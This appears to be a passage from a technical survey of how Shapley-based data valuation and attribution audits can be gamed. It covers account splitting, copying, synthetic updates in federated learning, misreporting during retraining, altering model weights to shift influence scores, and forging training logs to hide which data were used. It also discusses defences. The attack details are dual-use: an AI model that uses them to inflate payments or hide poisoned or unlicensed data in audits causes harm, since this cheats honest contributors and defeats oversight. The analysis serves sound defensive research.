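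Copying data tends to raise a contributor's payment when returns diminish, as they do when the data overlap with what other people supply. In the example where A and B need each other, a second copy of A's whole dataset would instead lower A's total payment from 1/2 to 1/3, because the copy makes A's data more likely to join before B's, when they add nothing.

Han and colleagues tested the attack on forest-cover records and two image collections, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with three to five honest providers and one who kept adding copies. As the theory assumes, average contributions fell as groups grew, and a copy added almost nothing to a group that already contained one. The copier's share of the Shapley payments rose in every setting.

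### Why Banzhaf and leave-one-out resist some manipulations

The table gives the manipulator's total payment in two of the examples above. In the first, A splits indispensable data among its accounts. In the second, the provider in the three-way market puts a full copy in each account.

| Accounts | Splitting: Shapley | Splitting: Banzhaf | Splitting: leave-one-out | Copying: Shapley | Copying: Banzhaf | Copying: leave-one-out |
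|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 2 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 10 | 2.82 | 0.04 | 0 |

The Banzhaf value includes each of the other accounts with probability 1/2, much like a datamodel fitted on random halves. A copy earns something only if all the other copies are absent, so opening a second account halves each payment and leaves the total unchanged. A third account halves each payment again, which reduces the total to three quarters of the original. The same arithmetic applies to splitting, where an account earns something only if all the others are present.

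As with the ten poisoned examples, leave-one-out gives no credit to interchangeable copies and full credit to every indispensable account. Training noise also affects it strongly. In a benchmark by Burnat and Davidson, a provider that split into three accounts received on average 0.41 times its original leave-one-out payment, with a standard error of 0.36 even after 50 runs.

The Banzhaf figures hold only if the platform leaves some of the money undistributed. When A splits into two accounts, the three accounts each have a Banzhaf value of 1/4, for a total of 3/4. If the platform scales the payments up to distribute the full value, each account gets 1/3 and A again gets 2/3 in total. Any rule that treats identical accounts alike and pays out the full value gives the same result. Han and colleagues' alternative, the Robust Shapley value, reduces the Shapley weights for small groups and can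 also pay out less than the full value.

These rules also don't protect the other providers. When A splits into two accounts, its unscaled Banzhaf payment stays at 1/2, but B's falls from 1/2 to 1/4. A provider could therefore cut a rival's income without reducing its own.

### The contributor who only copies others

Han and colleagues call a rule robust if a provider can't raise its payment by copying its own data. A provider with no data of its own would otherwise be paid nothing, so any payment is a gain. In *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, Lee and colleagues call these providers "pure infringers" and point out that the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out don't stop them.

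Suppose an infringer joins the three-way market with a copy of the first provider's dataset. Under the Shapley value, the first provider's payment falls from 2 to 7/6, and the infringer also gets 7/6. Under the Banzhaf value, they each get 1. Under leave-one-out, the infringer gets 0, but the first provider's payment also falls from 1 to 0.

Changing a semivalue's weights can't prevent the owner and the infringer from being paid the same for identical data, because every semivalue satisfies the symmetry axiom. To pay them differently, a platform needs evidence of who had the data first.

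### Grouping near-identical data before valuation

Burnat and Davidson propose what they call quotient semivalues, which use clusters of similar data as the players. The calculation has four steps:

1. Link submitted examples that appear to be versions of the same thing. The evidence can be matching file hashes, licence records, or similar embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent an example's content.
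2. Treat everything connected by such links as one cluster and replace it with a standard representative, such as a single copy of each example.
3. Calculate the Shapley value, or another semivalue, with the clusters as players.
4. Divide each cluster's payment among the accounts that contributed to it.

A manipulation provably gains nothing if it leaves the clusters and their representatives unchanged and the last step gives a provider the same total share however many accounts it uses. If the platform can still match the clusters before and after the manipulation, the gain is at most the sum of four errors, which come from data that escape into new clusters, changes in the value of the existing clusters, unequal division within clusters, and the estimation of the values.

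In their main benchmark, eight providers each supply 60 artificial examples for a logistic regression. The table shows a manipulating provider's payment as a multiple of what it would receive if it were honest, averaged over 50 runs. The platform links two examples if their cosine similarity is at least the threshold of 0.99.

| Manipulation | Shapley, by account | Banzhaf, by account, unscaled | Clusters, threshold 0.99 | Clusters, true owners known |
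|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting into three accounts | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Exact copies in several accounts | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Near-copies in several accounts | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Clustering removes the gain from copying but not the gain from a pure split, in which no two accounts hold similar examples. Records of where each example came from don't help either, because the parts of a split dataset have different sources. The platform needs to know that the accounts have the same owner, for example from identity checks, linked payment details or a shared licence.

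A loose threshold can make splitting more profitable than no defence would. At 0.85, the gain from a pure split rose to 1.84, compared with 1.60 without any defence, because the platform merged unrelated providers into clusters and divided each cluster's payment equally among its accounts. If a cluster contains one honest provider and three of the manipulator's accounts, the manipulator receives three quarters of the payment.

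Burnat and Davidson measured this effect by adding errors to a perfect record of ownership. When they wrongly linked 40 per cent of unrelated pairs, the gain from near-copies reached 2.46, compared with 1.71 under the ordinary Shapley value. Removing 40 per cent of the correct links raised it only to 1.13. With 20 per cent of unrelated pairs wrongly linked, dividing the money according to the number of distinct examples each account supplied, instead of equally, cut the gain from 1.80 to 1.38. But the platform must then decide who owns an example that several accounts have submitted.

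The right threshold also depends on the kind of data. Burnat and Davidson repeated the near-copy attack on CIFAR-10 photographs and AG News articles, with four providers of 50 examples each. Thresholds of 0.90 and above removed the gain for photographs, while thresholds of 0.90 and below removed it for articles. With articles and a threshold of 0.95 or above, the provider still received 1.78 times its honest payment.

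The reversal comes from the scale of the embeddings. The benchmark makes near-copies by adding random noise to an example's features. The image embeddings are about 28 times as long as the text embeddings, so the same noise hardly changes the direction of an image embedding. A photograph and its near-copy typically have a cosine similarity above 0.999, but an article and its near-copy can have one as low as 0.92, so a strict threshold misses the copy. A threshold that is too low fails for both kinds of data because links form chains. If A's data resemble B's, and B's resemble C's, all three end up in one cluster.

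A platform can estimate a workable range of thresholds in advance by simulating how readily honest providers merge and how similar the expected near-copies are. This gave 0.88 to 1.00 for CIFAR-10 and 0.84 to 0.92 for AG News. Burnat and Davidson also predicted a range of 0.78 to 1.00 for the image collection STL-10 before testing the defence on it. The manipulator's payment doubled at thresholds of 0.65 and below, and returned to the honest level at 0.80 and above, as predicted. But even under the ordinary Shapley value, near-copies gained nothing on STL-10 and only 7 per cent on CIFAR-10. The image tests therefore mainly show that a bad threshold can make copying profitable, while the evidence that a good threshold removes an existing gain from copying comes from the text and artificial data.

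Copies disguised with random noise are also much easier to detect than careful paraphrases or translations, and these experiments don't test clustering on either. The guarantees cover only payments. If the developer trains the final model on the raw submissions, the copies can still give some examples extra influence over it.

People can also still get paid for copying someone else's data. The owner's and the infringer's examples fall into the same cluster, and if the cluster's payment is split equally, each gets half. Burnat and Davidson note that a platform that sees only data and account names can't distinguish one person who submits the same data from two accounts from two people who submitted it independently.

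### Adding up the values of single examples

A pure split changes which account holds each example but leaves the examples themselves alone. The repair that Lee and colleagues propose in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* uses this fact. The platform calculates the Shapley value of every example and pays each provider the sum of its examples' values:

$$\text{FGSV}(G)=\sum_{i\in G}\varphi_i,$$

where $G$ is the provider's data. In the example with four similar batches, every batch is worth 75/4 = 18.75 points. B's two batches bring in 37.5 whether they are in one account or two, and A's payment doesn't change either.

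Lee and colleagues prove that this is the only group value that satisfies versions of Shapley's four axioms and a fifth, faithfulness, which requires a group's value to stay the same however other people divide their data. The impossibility theorem still holds, but it doesn't apply here because it concerns payments calculated with accounts, rather than training examples, as the players.

With the new value, dividing Google's and Sprite's images in the logo experiment no longer changed the brands' royalties much. The new value also made rankings more consistent when nobody was cheating. Lee and colleagues took data on 442 diabetes patients and grouped them in seven ways by sex, age and body mass index. When they treated each group as one player, each of the three age groups was the most valuable under at least one grouping. With the new value, the youngest patients ranked first under all seven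 groupings.

The only evidence of ownership this method needs is which account submitted each example. But it needs many more evaluations than a calculation with a few dozen accounts, and each evaluation may mean training a model. Lee and colleagues' algorithm reduces the number of evaluations. For a provider with a fixed share of the data, that number grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples, rather than roughly with its square, as it does when estimating each example's value separately and adding up the results.

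But a provider can still change the number of examples by submitting copies or by splitting one document into pieces that are useful only together. Splitting would repeat the A and B example on a smaller scale. An infringer can also copy other people's most valuable examples. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates first, and say that defending against copiers and shell companies at the same time remains an open problem in general.

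Burnat and Davidson describe a way to combine the two repairs. The platform first merges the copies it recognises into single units, each with a fixed owner. It then calculates every unit's Shapley value and pays each provider the total for its units. Providers would then gain nothing by moving units between accounts or submitting copies that the platform recognised. Burnat and Davidson do not report testing the combination, which would still need a rule for units that several people claim.

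### Paying for variety instead of performance

Another approach is to stop measuring performance and pay for how much variety a dataset contains. *OpenDataVal* (2023), a benchmark of valuation methods, describes a version by Xu and colleagues that calculates Shapley values from the volume of the data:

$$v(S)=\sqrt{\left|\det\sum_{i\in S}x_i x_i^\top\right|},$$

where $x_i$ is the list of numbers that describes example $i$. The volume is large when the examples point in many different directions. The platform needs no test set, so a supplier has no test questions to copy or imitate.

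The unmodified formula does not protect against copying. If every example appears twice, the volume grows by a factor of $2^{d/2}$, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features, that is a factor of 32. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) mentions a modified version, robust volume, designed to withstand replication. According to Burnat and Davidson, it does so by construction but doesn't address pure splits or paraphrases.

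Volume also ignores labels, so a supplier would earn the same for a dataset with every label wrong. *OpenDataVal* cites earlier work that often found this to be the main reason the method performed poorly. Moving an example far from the others can also increase the volume, so a supplier could profit from strange data, much as with influence functions.

*LAVA* (2023) takes labels into account by measuring the distance between the training data and a set of validation data. Repeating the whole training set up to five times left the distance unchanged, but repeating a single valuable example should increase it, since the training data become less balanced. Volume and distance can both be calculated without evidence of where the data came from. Neither can identify an infringer, because a stolen dataset has exactly the same volume and distance as the original.

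### Paying according to who came first

If a platform knows which data came from which, it can pay for copies based only on what they add to the originals. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2024) considers a company that packages other people's data and sells the resulting model. Under the ordinary Shapley value, the company can collect half of the money by duplicating everything the creators supplied.

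Their alternative divides the data into ordered classes, such as originals first and derived data second. It averages contributions only over orders in which earlier classes join first. Each class's total payment then equals the value it adds to the classes before it. If the originals raise accuracy by 60 points and exact copies add nothing, the creators get 60 and the packager gets 0, instead of 30 each. If the packager makes useful variations that add 5 points, it gets 5.

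*Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to services such as checking labels, and to training in several stages. In one example, two suppliers provide identical data at different stages. The first dataset improves the model by five units and the second by one, so the suppliers earn five and one. Under the ordinary Shapley value, each could earn three. Paying less for the later dataset makes sense if it is a copy, but the second supplier may have done just as much work to collect the data independently.

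A simple sequence of classes can't always describe who copied whom. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a graph in which an arrow from one dataset to another means the first must join before the second. The platform can also set weights so that less trusted contributors tend to join later, when their data usually add less value.

The method was tested in a simulated market with eight providers, each supplying 100 images. One provider owned the original images, another rotated or blurred them, and four used generative models to make new ones. A copier took half its images from the owner and half from the provider of altered images. A poisoner copied in the same way but gave the images random labels. On handwritten digits, the ordinary Shapley value overpaid the copier. Simply placing all the original images before all the others still left the copier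 with a positive value. With the full graph, the copier's value could fall below zero.

Of the repairs described here, this one comes closest to dealing with a contributor who only copies others. But the experiment gave the platform a correct graph. In a real market, the platform would have to build one from timestamps, processing logs and records of earlier versions. Burnat and Davidson point out that the priority-based value doesn't check whether the graph is correct. If two suppliers claim the same discovery, the payments depend heavily on whether the platform accepts only one claim, and which one, or accepts both as independent discoveries.

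Lee and colleagues' method finds which arrows matter most by changing one at a time and recalculating the values. They tested it on a model that predicts income, with 12 personal characteristics as the players instead of data providers. Most single changes shifted the values by less than 5 per cent, but a few had a much larger effect. A platform could use the method to find the arrows with the largest effects and check those first.

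The weights are also open to dispute. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to handle circular priorities, such as three language models that each beat the next in users' votes. Different ways of balancing the votes against the individual weights produced substantially different values from the same data.

A false record of origin can also do more harm than no record. If an infringer registers an exact copy before the owner registers the original, a rule based on registration order pays the infringer the data's full value and the owner nothing. The ordinary Shapley value would pay them equally.

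## Shapley values and data tailored to the evaluator

A supplier with a single account and no copied data can still raise its Shapley value by choosing data that suit the utility function $v$. Usually $v$ measures a model's accuracy on a validation set that the platform holds, but somebody has to decide what counts as a good model.

### Many defensible measures of value

Shapley's axioms hold for any utility, so they don't help anyone choose a utility. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, valued the same training examples twice, first by accuracy and then by the F1 score, a common alternative that balances missed cases against false alarms. Kendall's τ between the two Shapley rankings was 0.95 on one dataset but −0.47 on a dataset of credit records, where examples that ranked high by accuracy tended to rank low by F1. The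 two Banzhaf rankings agreed more closely than the Shapley rankings on seven of the eight datasets, with a τ of 0.87 on the credit records.

Other choices are harder to notice. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (Diehl and Wilson, 2025) gives the example of an analyst who fits a linear regression with 100 variables to 1,000 records. The Shapley formula also needs the value of models trained on 80 records or on three, for which ordinary regression has no unique solution. The analyst can count such models as worthless or fit them by another method. Both choices are reasonable, and neither affects the final model. Diehl and Wilson varied the size below which a group counts as worthless, from zero to a tenth of the data. On a credit dataset, the gap between a typical example's best and worst payout was about five times the average payout, and about fifteen times for some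 examples.

Whoever runs the valuation can therefore favour chosen contributors by picking a convenient measure. Diehl and Wilson show that searching for the best one adds fairly little computation to the valuation. They conclude that publishing the measure may not be enough, and that contributors or regulators may need to limit which measures a platform can choose.

### Sharing credit for what the model already knows

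Suppliers can also use the measure to work out what to supply. Suppose the validation set contains ten kinds of picture in equal numbers, and the model recognises every picture of a kind if at least one supplier provides examples of it, and none otherwise. Covering a kind then adds 10 points of accuracy. If $k$ suppliers cover a kind, each is equally likely to be the first of them to join, so each earns $10/k$ points for it.

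A supplier that is the only source of ship pictures earns 10 points for them. If a second supplier adds a few good synthetic ship pictures, the final model is no more accurate, but each of the two now earns 5 points. The second supplier would earn only 1 point for adding a kind of picture that nine others already supply, so it does best to imitate whatever is scarce.

### A small synthetic addition in federated learning

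In federated learning, a server sends the current shared model to all participants. Each trains it on its own data and returns the change in the weights, called an update, and the server averages the updates to make the next model. The server can also combine the updates from different groups of participants and test the resulting models on a validation set. To compute the federated Shapley value, it does this in every round and adds up each participant's contributions.

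The attack that Gao and colleagues presented at ICML 2026 exploits gaps in the classes that participants' data covers. They divided each of three image collections among ten participants, giving each participant about 3,000 images from only some of the classes. The lowest-scoring participant then added a small batch of synthetic images from classes for which it had few or no images. It made them with a generator already trained on similar pictures and adjusted them in every round so that its update would point in the direction the shared model was already improving.

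| Images | Network | Attacker's share of credit (%) | Attacker's rank | Model's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 5.5 → 16.8 | 10 → 2 | 76.8 → 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10 | 0.0 → 7.6 | 10 → 6 | 70.1 → 77.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 0.0 → 11.6 | 10 → 4 | 71.6 → 69.7 |
| FashionMNIST | ResNet-18 | 0.0 → 7.4 | 10 → 6 | 73.1 → 72.2 |
| FashionMNIST | WRN-28-10 | 0.0 → 8.9 | 10 → 7 | 64.5 → 60.1 |
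| FashionMNIST | VGG16 | 0.0 → 10.7 | 10 → 5 | 73.2 → 69.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet-18 | 0.0 → 9.3 | 10 → 6 | 84.1 → 81.2 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | WRN-28-10 | 0.0 → 9.5 | 10 → 7 | 75.7 → 77.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | VGG16 | 0.0 → 12.6 | 10 → 6 | 83.5 → 81.1 |

An equal split would give everyone 10 per cent, so the attack typically turned the lowest scorer into a roughly average one. It reached the top half of the ranking in three of the nine settings. The zeros exaggerate the change somewhat. Raw scores can be negative, and Gao and colleagues subtract the lowest one before computing shares, so a zero means last place and not necessarily a worthless contribution. (The 5.5 in the first row doesn't fit that description.)

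The shares add up to 100 per cent, so the attacker's gain comes out of the other participants' shares. In the first row, the nine honest participants' combined share fell from 94.5 to 83.2 per cent. A few of them kept their share or gained slightly, so the attack also changed how honest participants ranked against one another.

Accuracy fell in six of the nine settings, by up to 4.4 points, and rose by 7.1 points in one. Without error bars, it is hard to tell how much of this is chance. Gao and colleagues describe accuracy as preserved, which is fair by comparison with the drop of 7 to 13 points when a participant mislabels its data.

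The attack also raised the attacker's share under leave-one-out in the one setting reported. Participants who already ranked high gained little. The new attack lifted a last-placed participant to fourth place, while the Shadow and Outlier Attacks, which Wang and colleagues designed for centrally held data, lifted one to sixth and eighth, respectively.

The paper isn't entirely clear about how much the attacker knew. Under its threat model, the attacker can estimate the direction of improvement from successive shared models, which every participant receives. Elsewhere the paper describes using the median of the honest participants' updates, which a real attacker couldn't see. If the experiments used the median, they may overstate what an ordinary participant could achieve.

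### Checks that look for harm

Defences in federated learning are mostly designed to detect participants who damage the model. An accuracy check is unlikely to flag this attack, because the synthetic images are meant to improve the model. Another common defence, geometry-based trimming, discards updates that lie far from the rest. Gao and colleagues tested trimming in three settings, and it discarded the attacker's update in 0 to 2 per cent of rounds, compared with the 10 per cent expected from picking one participant at random.

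Trimming did worse than chance because the attacker keeps its update close to the typical one. An honest hospital with unusual patients is likely to send a less typical update than the attacker, so a stricter filter would probably exclude the hospital first. Trimming was the only defence Gao and colleagues tried, and it was not designed to protect scores.

An earlier attack, *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024), needs no useful data. A participant predicts the next shared model from the previous few and sends that prediction instead of training on its own data. On one network, this took 0.004 seconds per round, compared with 1.10 seconds for real training. The attack worked against five scoring methods, including the federated Shapley value and leave-one-out, without lowering the final model's accuracy. Xu and colleagues tried six countermeasures and judged all of them inadequate.

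### How much of the extra credit is undeserved

The participant in ACE repeats what the others have already taught the model, so it has earned no credit. The case of Gao and colleagues is less clear-cut because their synthetic images come from a generator trained on outside pictures, which may contain information that no participant has. If the 7.1-point improvement on CIFAR-10 is real, the attacker deserves some of its extra credit. In the six settings where accuracy fell, no visible benefit justified the extra credit.

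One of their comparisons suggests that much of the credit comes from agreeing with the group. The last-placed participant received 10.5 per cent of the credit when it sent an update that pointed in the reference direction, without any synthetic images, and 16.3 per cent when it used the full attack.

*Proper Dataset Valuation by Pointwise Mutual Information* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to distinguish useful additions to a dataset from cosmetic ones. Let $\theta$ be the true parameters of the process that generates the data. The paper calls a change to a dataset $D$ strategic if the new version depends on $\theta$ only through $D$. Adding synthetic examples from a model trained on $D$ is strategic, for instance. A theorem of David Blackwell then implies that the best model learnable from the changed data has an expected loss at least as high as the best model learnable from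 $D$. Examples from an outside source may add information and so may not be strategic. The attacker's images would probably not count as strategic relative to the attacker's own data, but they could still add no information to the group's combined data.

Chen and colleagues score a dataset by its mutual information with the test data, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They estimate it with Bayesian models. In their experiments, some changes made a dataset less informative while making it resemble the test set. Such changes could raise test accuracy, but they lowered the new score. The method needs a statistical model that suits the data and a test set that suppliers haven't seen. A leaked test set carries information about $\theta$, so a supplier who copied it would score very well.

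### Misreporting data during the valuation

A participant can also train the real model honestly and cheat only when the server measures contributions. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) considers federated systems that divide each participant's data into blocks, calculate every block's value and pay the participant the total. To calculate these values, the server asks participants to retrain on many combinations of blocks, but it can't see which data they actually use.

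Any valuation rule that satisfies Shapley's linearity axiom pays participant $i$ a weighted sum

$$\varphi_i=\sum_S \beta_i(S)\,v(S),$$

where $S$ runs over all combinations of blocks. For the Shapley value, the weight $\beta_i(S)$ is positive when participant $i$ owns a larger fraction of the blocks in $S$ than of all the blocks, and negative when it owns a smaller fraction. The participant therefore gains if models in which it is over-represented do well and models in which it is under-represented do badly.

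Suppose A owns two blocks of data and B owns one. A model trained on any one block scores 40 points, on any two 60, and on all three 70. If A is honest, its Shapley value is 46.7 points and B's is 23.3. But A can cheat in two ways. When the server requests a model trained on one of A's blocks together with B's, A trains on nonsense, and the model scores 40 instead of 60. When the server requests a model trained on one of A's blocks alone, A secretly uses both, and the model scores 60 instead of 40. A's Shapley value then rises to 60 and B's falls to 10, although the final model still scores 70.

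Zheng and colleagues tested the attack with three participants and 11 or 12 blocks, choosing the attacker at random in each of 90 runs. The table shows the average percentage increase in the attacker's value.

| Valuation rule | Apartment rents | Bank marketing | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 139 | 106 | 210 |
| Leave-one-out | 53,265 | 5,539 | 9,738 |
| Banzhaf | 348 | 81 | 262 |
| Beta Shapley | 16 | 0 | 0 |
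| Truth-Shapley | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Leave-one-out is especially vulnerable because the attacker only has to sabotage the runs that leave out one of its own blocks, which makes each of those blocks look indispensable. The percentages are also large because the honest values were close to zero. Beta Shapley, a semivalue that here gives more weight to small groups, held up well, but Zheng and colleagues warn that this may not last. In the bank and diabetes tests, the attacker could only make models worse and avoided changes that would have raised the other participants' values, and no combination of blocks met those conditions under Beta Shapley.

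The false values also led to worse data selection. When the server used Shapley values to choose the two best blocks of rental data, the attack lowered the resulting model's accuracy from 89.9 to 83.5 per cent.

### Making honest reports the best strategy

Zheng and colleagues' remedy, Truth-Shapley, first calculates an ordinary Shapley value with whole participants as the players, then uses a second Shapley calculation to divide each participant's payment among its blocks. In the example, A gets 45 points and B gets 25. These amounts depend only on the models trained on all of A's data, all of B's data, or both. A gains nothing by lying about a single block, and it would lower its own payment by sabotaging the model trained on all its data. The zeros in the table follow from this design, so they confirm the theory more than they test it.

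Zheng and colleagues prove that honest reporting then gives a participant its highest expected payment, whatever it believes the others will report. The proof assumes that each participant believes its true, complete dataset is the best one it could use to improve the model. A participant who also wants to poison the model breaks this assumption, a case Zheng and colleagues leave unresolved. The exact calculation also requires a number of retrainings that grows exponentially with the number of participants and with the number of blocks each one has.

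Truth-Shapley also conflicts with a defense against account splitting. Lee and colleagues prevent gains from splitting by adding up the values of single examples, but the overvaluation attack inflates such totals when participants do their own retraining. Truth-Shapley treats each account as a player, so participants can again gain by splitting. If A registers its two blocks under separate names, its total rises from 45 to 46.7. A platform that holds all the data can avoid the conflict by doing the retraining itself, but a federated server can't.

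Honest reporting here only means using the same data in the valuation as in the real training. If a participant believes that its images plus some synthetic ones make the best model, the mixture counts as its true dataset, and Truth-Shapley rewards the participant for using it in both. Burnat and Davidson also leave the truthfulness of the data's content outside their mechanism and suggest audits, procurement rules or legal enforcement. They cite 2026 work by Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy on encouraging truthful submissions to a data market, but it concerns the much simpler task of estimating a mean.

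### Secret and refreshed validation sets

A platform can make it harder for a supplier to fit its data to particular test questions by keeping the validation set secret or replacing it regularly. But the supplier can still infer from the task what the test is likely to cover. In the example with ten kinds of picture, the second supplier only needed to know that the test would include ships and that few others had supplied any. It would have earned the same 5 points if the platform had replaced the ship pictures in the test with new ones.

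Attackers have succeeded without seeing the validation set. The participant in ACE had no access to its own scores or the server's validation data, and Gao and colleagues' participant knew only the general type of scoring. In federated learning, participants can tell from the shared models which way the weights are meant to move. The supplier in Wang and colleagues' central scheme couldn't see the validation set either, and their reasoning still holds if each round uses new validation examples from the same distribution.

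However, none of these experiments compared the same attack on a known, a secret and a refreshed validation set, so they don't show how much keeping the set secret or refreshing it reduces the gain from the attack. There appears to be no published test of this. Burnat and Davidson name data curated for the evaluator's validation set as a threat, but they didn't test that attack.

Changing the mix of questions unpredictably should make tailoring harder than drawing new questions of the same kinds would. But the score would partly reflect a task that the model's users don't have. Secrecy also makes it harder to detect the biased choice of measure that Diehl and Wilson describe. A platform could deposit its measure and validation set with an auditor before suppliers submit anything, and publish both after paying. Suppliers could then check that the platform hadn't adjusted the measure to favour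 someone's data, though they would also learn what to expect in the next round.

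## When the audited party controls the model or the training record

A platform that deposits its attribution measure and validation set with an auditor commits to how it will score data, but it still chooses what the auditor examines. An attribution audit depends on the trained model, the training data and the training procedure, which includes the starting weights, the order of the examples and the number of passes through the data. The audited company often supplies all of these, so an auditor can calculate every score correctly and still get the result the company wanted.

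### Changing the weights and leaving the data alone

The main evidence on doctored models is *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2026), the final version of the 2024 work described earlier. In the paper's scenario, the company tampers only with the model's weights and leaves the data and the influence calculation unaltered.

Making up the scores would be simpler, but Yadav and colleagues describe a check that would catch arbitrary numbers. An influence score is the query's gradient multiplied by terms that don't depend on the query. An auditor who has the scores for as many suitable queries as the model has weights can therefore calculate what every other query's score should be, without the training data. But a company that doubled all of one supplier's scores would pass, because doubling them preserves this relationship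 between scores and gradients. The check would also require billions of queries for a model with billions of weights.

In the targeted attack, the company searches near the honest weights for a model that gives one chosen training image more influence and gives less to the images that outrank it. Yadav and colleagues tried this on 50 randomly chosen images from each of three collections:

| Images | Honest accuracy (%) | Reached first place, at most 3 points of accuracy lost (%) | Reached first place, any loss allowed (%) | Accuracy lost in that case (points) |
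|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.8 | 64 | 90 | 5.7 |
| Pets | 92.2 | 88 | 94 | 5.4 |
| Everyday objects | 94.9 | 74 | 85 | 3.8 |

Images that started near the top or bottom of the ranking were the easiest to move to first place, because their scores were the most sensitive to the weights. A company could therefore make one of the most harmful images in the set rank as the most valuable.

When Yadav and colleagues computed the scores with test images that the company had not seen, the attack succeeded more often as more of the top ranks counted as a success. A secret test set therefore gives more protection to a scheme that pays for only the few highest-ranked examples than to one that pays for hundreds.

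They also proved that, for any k, there are a training set, a test set and a target for which no logistic regression ranks the target in the top k. In the proof, whatever the model's weights, the target pushes the query's loss in one direction and enough other examples push it in the other. This rules out an attack that always works, but an auditor can't use it to work out how many examples in a real dataset are safe.

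The other attack has no particular target. It interferes with a published method for making models fairer. The method trains a base model, uses its influence scores to decide how heavily each training example should count, and then trains a new model on the reweighted data. The company multiplies all the base model's weights by the same positive number, which changes the predicted probabilities but not the predicted labels or the accuracy. Suppose the base model gives the correct labels of two training examples probabilities of 0.73 and 0.95. Each example's gradient is multiplied by the probability of the wrong label, which is 0.27 for the first and 0.05 for the second, a ratio of about 5. If the company triples the base model's weights, the ratio rises to about 330.

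Yadav and colleagues tested this on standard datasets for predicting income, credit risk and rearrest. They measured fairness by the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions. The attack widened this gap in the final models by up to 16 per cent, while their test accuracy stayed about the same.

All of these models were logistic regressions, trained either on image features from a fixed network or on tables of personal data. An auditor who has the honest data can defend against both attacks on such models. The influence formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of the loss, so Yadav and colleagues suggest checking whether it has. The auditor could also retrain the model and compare the weights. Neither check works well for a large neural network, because honest training usually stops before an exact minimum and can end at many different sets of weights.

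### What a false record does to the scores

The company can also leave the model unchanged and misreport what it was trained on. Attribution methods score only the examples on the list they are given. If the list omits a poisoned document, no method can identify that document as the cause of a bad output, and the listed examples that most resemble it are blamed instead. Similarly, if authors are paid based on attribution, leaving a book off the list means its author gets nothing for it.

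The number of repetitions also matters. Suppose a developer trains on a book ten times but records only one pass. TracIn's sum will then include only about a tenth of the steps in which the book changed the weights. An influence function may also give the book a low score, because the extra passes have shrunk its gradients. In Yadav and colleagues' tests, secretly training on the target image more often never made it rank first, however much accuracy they gave up. They don't explain why, but shrinking gradients are a likely reason.

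A training record can mislead even if every entry is accurate. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would license training data, points out that a developer could train on privately scraped data first and on the trust's data afterwards. If the record begins with the second stage, it omits the scraped data that shaped the starting weights. Any audit that covers only fine-tuning misses earlier training data in the same way.

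### Forging a training record

The usual evidence for a training record is a log of checkpoints and the batch of examples used between each consecutive pair. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the standard test, in which a verifier repeats the recorded update from each checkpoint and accepts the log if every result is close enough to the next checkpoint.

In 2022, Thudi and colleagues argued that such a log can't prove which data a developer used. A model's update depends only on the average gradient of the batch, and two different batches can have nearly the same average. A developer can therefore keep the checkpoints and forge the log by replacing any batch that contains an awkward document with one that doesn't. Thudi and colleagues proved that if the original and substitute data come from the same distribution, the chance of finding a close enough substitute approaches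 certainty as batches grow, for any tolerance above zero. The same weights could then have come from training with or without the document, so nobody can prove either from the weights alone. A developer could falsely deny using a book, or claim to have deleted someone's data after changing only the log.

A verifier has to decide how large an error to accept, because even honest repetitions of the same training differ slightly. Computers round numbers, and graphics processors don't always add them in the same order. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured this noise on four networks with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, then ran the published forging attacks on the same training logs. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, the noise on a single machine was at most about one millionth. When the attacks had to replace a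 whole batch, their errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the noise, so an informed verifier would have caught them.

Forging was easier in two situations. The first was using bfloat16, a less precise number format, where honest noise is greater and the gap between that noise and the error from forging a whole batch narrowed to a factor of about 100. The second was replacing a single example in a batch of 100, which sometimes produced an error no larger than the noise. Suliman and colleagues found that such a swap works best when the model already predicts the example well, because its gradient is then so small that almost any other well-learned example can replace it. Well-learned poison is therefore hard to find with gradient scores and easy to remove from the later part of a log. But the forger has to replace the example every time it appears, including early in training, when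 its gradient is still large.

Language-model developers commonly train in bfloat16 with large batches, conditions that make forgery easier. The largest network in these tests was thousands of times smaller than a typical language model, so the reassuring results may not hold for language models.

Suliman and colleagues proved that two different single examples never give the same gradient in a fully connected network, so a forger can't replace one example with another and match its gradient exactly. Larger batches can have infinitely many exact matches, but the matching inputs may not be valid images, whose brightness values must be whole numbers from 0 to 255. Suliman and colleagues know of no efficient way to find valid matches and conjecture that there isn't one.

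Setting the tolerance is also difficult. Baluta and colleagues argued that a verifier should accept no error, because a computation repeated on the same hardware and software can be made to give identical results. Suliman and colleagues got identical results this way for a small digit classifier, but the error rose to about one millionth on a different model of graphics processor. That is 100 times the noise they saw when they repeated ordinary training on one of the machines. A verifier who set the limit at that noise level would reject an honest developer who used different hardware.

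### Checking a sample of the run

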